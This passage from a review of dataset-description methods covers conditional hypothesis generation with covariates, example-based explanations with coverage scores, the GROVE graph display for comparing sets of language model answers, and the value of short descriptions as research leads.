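Zhong and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own finding that women mention family more often than men when describing happy moments. Women might mention other people more often in general, in which case family may not play a special role. Xu and colleagues give an example from American politics, where talk of national parks helps predict a speaker's party. Public land is unevenly spread across the states, so such talk may reflect where politicians come from more than what their parties believe.

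The simplest remedy is to compute validity separately for parents and non-parents, which gives zero for both groups in the invented example. But this only corrects descriptions already on the list. A search that doesn't account for parenthood may fill the list with differences that parenthood explains and miss the ones the researcher wants.

### Building background factors into the search

Xu and colleagues call their solution conditional hypothesis generation. The researcher names the background factors that matter (covariates), and the system looks for differences within the subgroups those factors define. It uses the autoencoder method of Movva and colleagues, changing only the regression that chooses the features, in one of two ways.

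One version subtracts averages. If *z* is the value of a feature for one text, and *y* is 1 for a text from A and 0 for a text from B, the system replaces them with

*z*′ = *z* − average *z* in the text's subgroup

*y*′ = *y* − average *y* in the text's subgroup.

The feature "mentions family" is 1 if a text mentions family and 0 if it doesn't. Its average among parents is 0.5 in both groups, so subtracting that average leaves an average of zero for parents in both A and B. The same happens with non-parents. The feature no longer helps to predict the group, so selecting it would not improve the regression. The system also gives more weight to texts from small subgroups, so that 100 texts from one subgroup count as much as 1,000 from another.

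This version assumes that a difference points the same way in every subgroup. The other version allows it to reverse by adding the product of each feature and each covariate to the regression. If *c* is 1 for texts written before 2011 and 0 for later ones, a feature's effect is

β + γ*c*.

With β = −1 and γ = 2, the feature indicates B in later texts and A in earlier ones. In an ordinary regression, the two effects would cancel out.

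The researchers tested both versions on summaries of US bills with planted differences. In three of the tests, the differences to find were within social policy topics, which made up 50%, 35% or 20% of group A. In the fourth, the differences reversed after 2011. These are average scores over ten runs, where 1 means the descriptions had the same meaning as the planted differences:

| Method | 50% of A | 35% of A | 20% of A | Reversal |
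|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting averages and reweighting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Subtracting averages only | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Adding products | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary autoencoder method | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Describing randomly split texts | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Describing texts chosen to show the answer | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Each version worked on the problem it was meant for and failed on the other, so the user has to judge in advance whether a reversal is likely. The product version probably did badly on rare topics because most of its products are zero, which leaves the regression few nonzero values to fit.

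When social policy was rare in A, the ordinary method did about as well as random texts, partly because the bills also differed on government and economic topics and the test gave no credit for finding those. Only the new methods were given information about which topics counted. The test therefore shows that a researcher's knowledge can steer the search, but not that the new methods search better without that knowledge. Putting the same knowledge into a prompt hardly helped, though, so the regression seems to be the right place for it.

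The results are weaker on a second measure, which compares the held-out texts that a description fits with those that the planted difference fits. On the social policy tests, the best version scored between 0.53 and 0.61, while descriptions of texts chosen to show the answer scored between 0.68 and 0.71. A description that sounds close to the right answer can still fit a noticeably different set of texts.

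#### What experts thought of the results

Xu and colleagues then used the reweighted version on the maths lessons, adjusting for how well teachers managed behaviour. They also used it to compare the parties' speeches in the US Congress of 2005–07, adjusting for whether a speech discussed policy or only procedure.

Each method produced ten descriptions per dataset, and 15 of the new method's 20 had counterparts on the ordinary method's lists. Experts rated the other five 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, compared with 2.50 for the ordinary method's five unmatched descriptions. In the lessons, for instance, the ordinary method found teachers telling students to hand out papers or put away materials, while the new one found teachers putting students in small groups and asking them to explain concepts to one another.

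Two experts rated each dataset, so each average is based on only ten ratings. Some of the new descriptions also reflect very small overall differences. For example, Republicans presented favourable economic statistics only 0.7 percentage points more often than Democrats. The difference may be larger within policy speeches, but a user would need separate figures for those speeches to know.

Both methods still found that Republicans more often asked for "unanimous consent", the phrase that Sengupta and colleagues linked to whichever party holds the majority. Republicans held the majority throughout that Congress, so no adjustment within those speeches could separate the effect of party from the effect of holding the majority. More generally, the method can't identify which covariates matter, and comparisons within subgroups become unreliable if the subgroups are too small. Even a difference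 that remains after the adjustment may not be causal.

### Explanations that keep examples and quantities

Another response to the limits of sentences is to show the user typical examples and count how many samples resemble each one. Babbar and colleagues did this with US census records from 1994, using nine examples, each a typical combination of age, education and income. One was a middle-aged person with a bachelor's degree and a high income. They matched every man and woman to the closest example, then, for each example, subtracted the share of women matched to it from the share of men. A larger share of men than women matched the high-income graduate.

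This is the same calculation as validity, with "is closest to this example" as the predicate. A list of sentences can leave people out, but here each person has exactly one closest example, so the nine shares add up to 100% on each side. The researchers also compare the average distance to each example, which can show that samples have changed even when the shares have not.

Examples are especially useful when people don't know what to listen or look for. The researchers used the same toolbox to compare 928 recordings of people with 864 of synthetic voices speaking the same two sentences, which they found hard to tell apart by ear. A neural network trained to separate the recordings picked out seven half-second segments, but the researchers had to put the difference into words themselves. People paused before speaking, while the synthetic voices started immediately. The pause might come from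 how the recordings were trimmed, so this finding needs the same checks as a written description.

The toolbox scores how much of the data the examples cover. A sample counts as covered if it is similar enough to at least one example. The cut-off for each example is a percentile of all the samples' similarities to it, and the final score averages coverage over all possible cut-offs. The seven voice segments scored 87.1 out of 100.

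Most of that seemingly high score follows from how it is calculated. If the cut-off excludes a share *x* of the samples, each example covers 1 − *x* of them by definition. Seven examples whose coverage overlapped only by chance would together cover 1 − *x*⁷, and averaging this over all values of *x* gives 7/8, or 87.5 out of 100. The score is therefore weak evidence that these seven segments represent the recordings well. Babbar and colleagues warn that using too many examples can inflate the score, and that their methods don't guarantee finding every difference. They suggest correcting each difference and running the comparison again.

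Examples also leave more work to the reader. To compare pictures of office objects with pictures of household objects, the toolbox selected 200 images from each set. These covered 64 of the 65 kinds of object, but a user would have to look through 400 pictures to learn what the phrases "office objects" and "household objects" convey immediately. The researchers think examples don't work at all for text, because it is unclear what the distance between two sentences means, so they used a table of percentages for ChatGPT's answers.

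### How people compare sets of answers

In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how people compare sets of language model answers without a written description. They first interviewed 13 researchers, who often read five to ten answers to the same prompt to get a sense of how a model behaves. The interviewees had no agreed way to measure how much texts vary. One had a set of stories with different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wasn't sure whether to call them similar.

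The team then built GROVE, which displays many answers as one graph. Words that the answers share become a single point, and each answer is a path through the points, so the user can see where answers agree and where they split. In three experiments, online participants used both the graph and a plain list of the answers:

- When they had to decide which of two sets was more varied, they were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph.
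- When they answered questions about a single set of 20 answers, such as which name appeared most often, they were about 6 points more accurate with the list.
- When they looked for specific differences between two sets of 20, they were 10 points more accurate with the list.

All three results are statistically significant, but the first depends on a proxy for variety. The researchers counted a set as more varied if the model had produced it at a higher temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random. The second result includes only the 26 of 44 participants who finished with both displays.

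Predicates also leave out variety, since no single text can be "more varied". A predicate such as "names the hero Elara" can describe one symptom of repetition, but measuring how repetitive a model is requires looking at the whole set. The success of the plain list suggests that systems should show some of the original texts beside each description. However, the experiments didn't include written descriptions, so they can't show how much a sentence would have helped or misled the participants.

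### Descriptions as leads

The people who build these systems reasonably defend a short description as a lead for someone to follow up. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues wrote that their system "only informs the decisions of the stakeholders". Its description of the "objective" texts in SUBJ as film plots was short and had no numbers attached, but it led the researchers to check the original paper.

A lead still has to be specific enough to follow up. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues rated how much a user would gain from learning each description, on a scale from 0 to 2. For a shop reading its customers' complaints, "says the wrench is missing" scores 2 because the shop can act on it. "Asks for a more durable product" scores 1, and "accuses the team pushing out a bad product" scores 0. Telling the proposer the user's goal raised the average score from 1.05 to 1.56, though the raters agreed only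 moderately.

The defence works best for a researcher who has the time and data to check each lead. It is weaker when a company or regulator treats the list as a finished report. It fails if someone concludes from a short list that two models are otherwise the same, because checking every lead can't uncover a difference the list leaves out.
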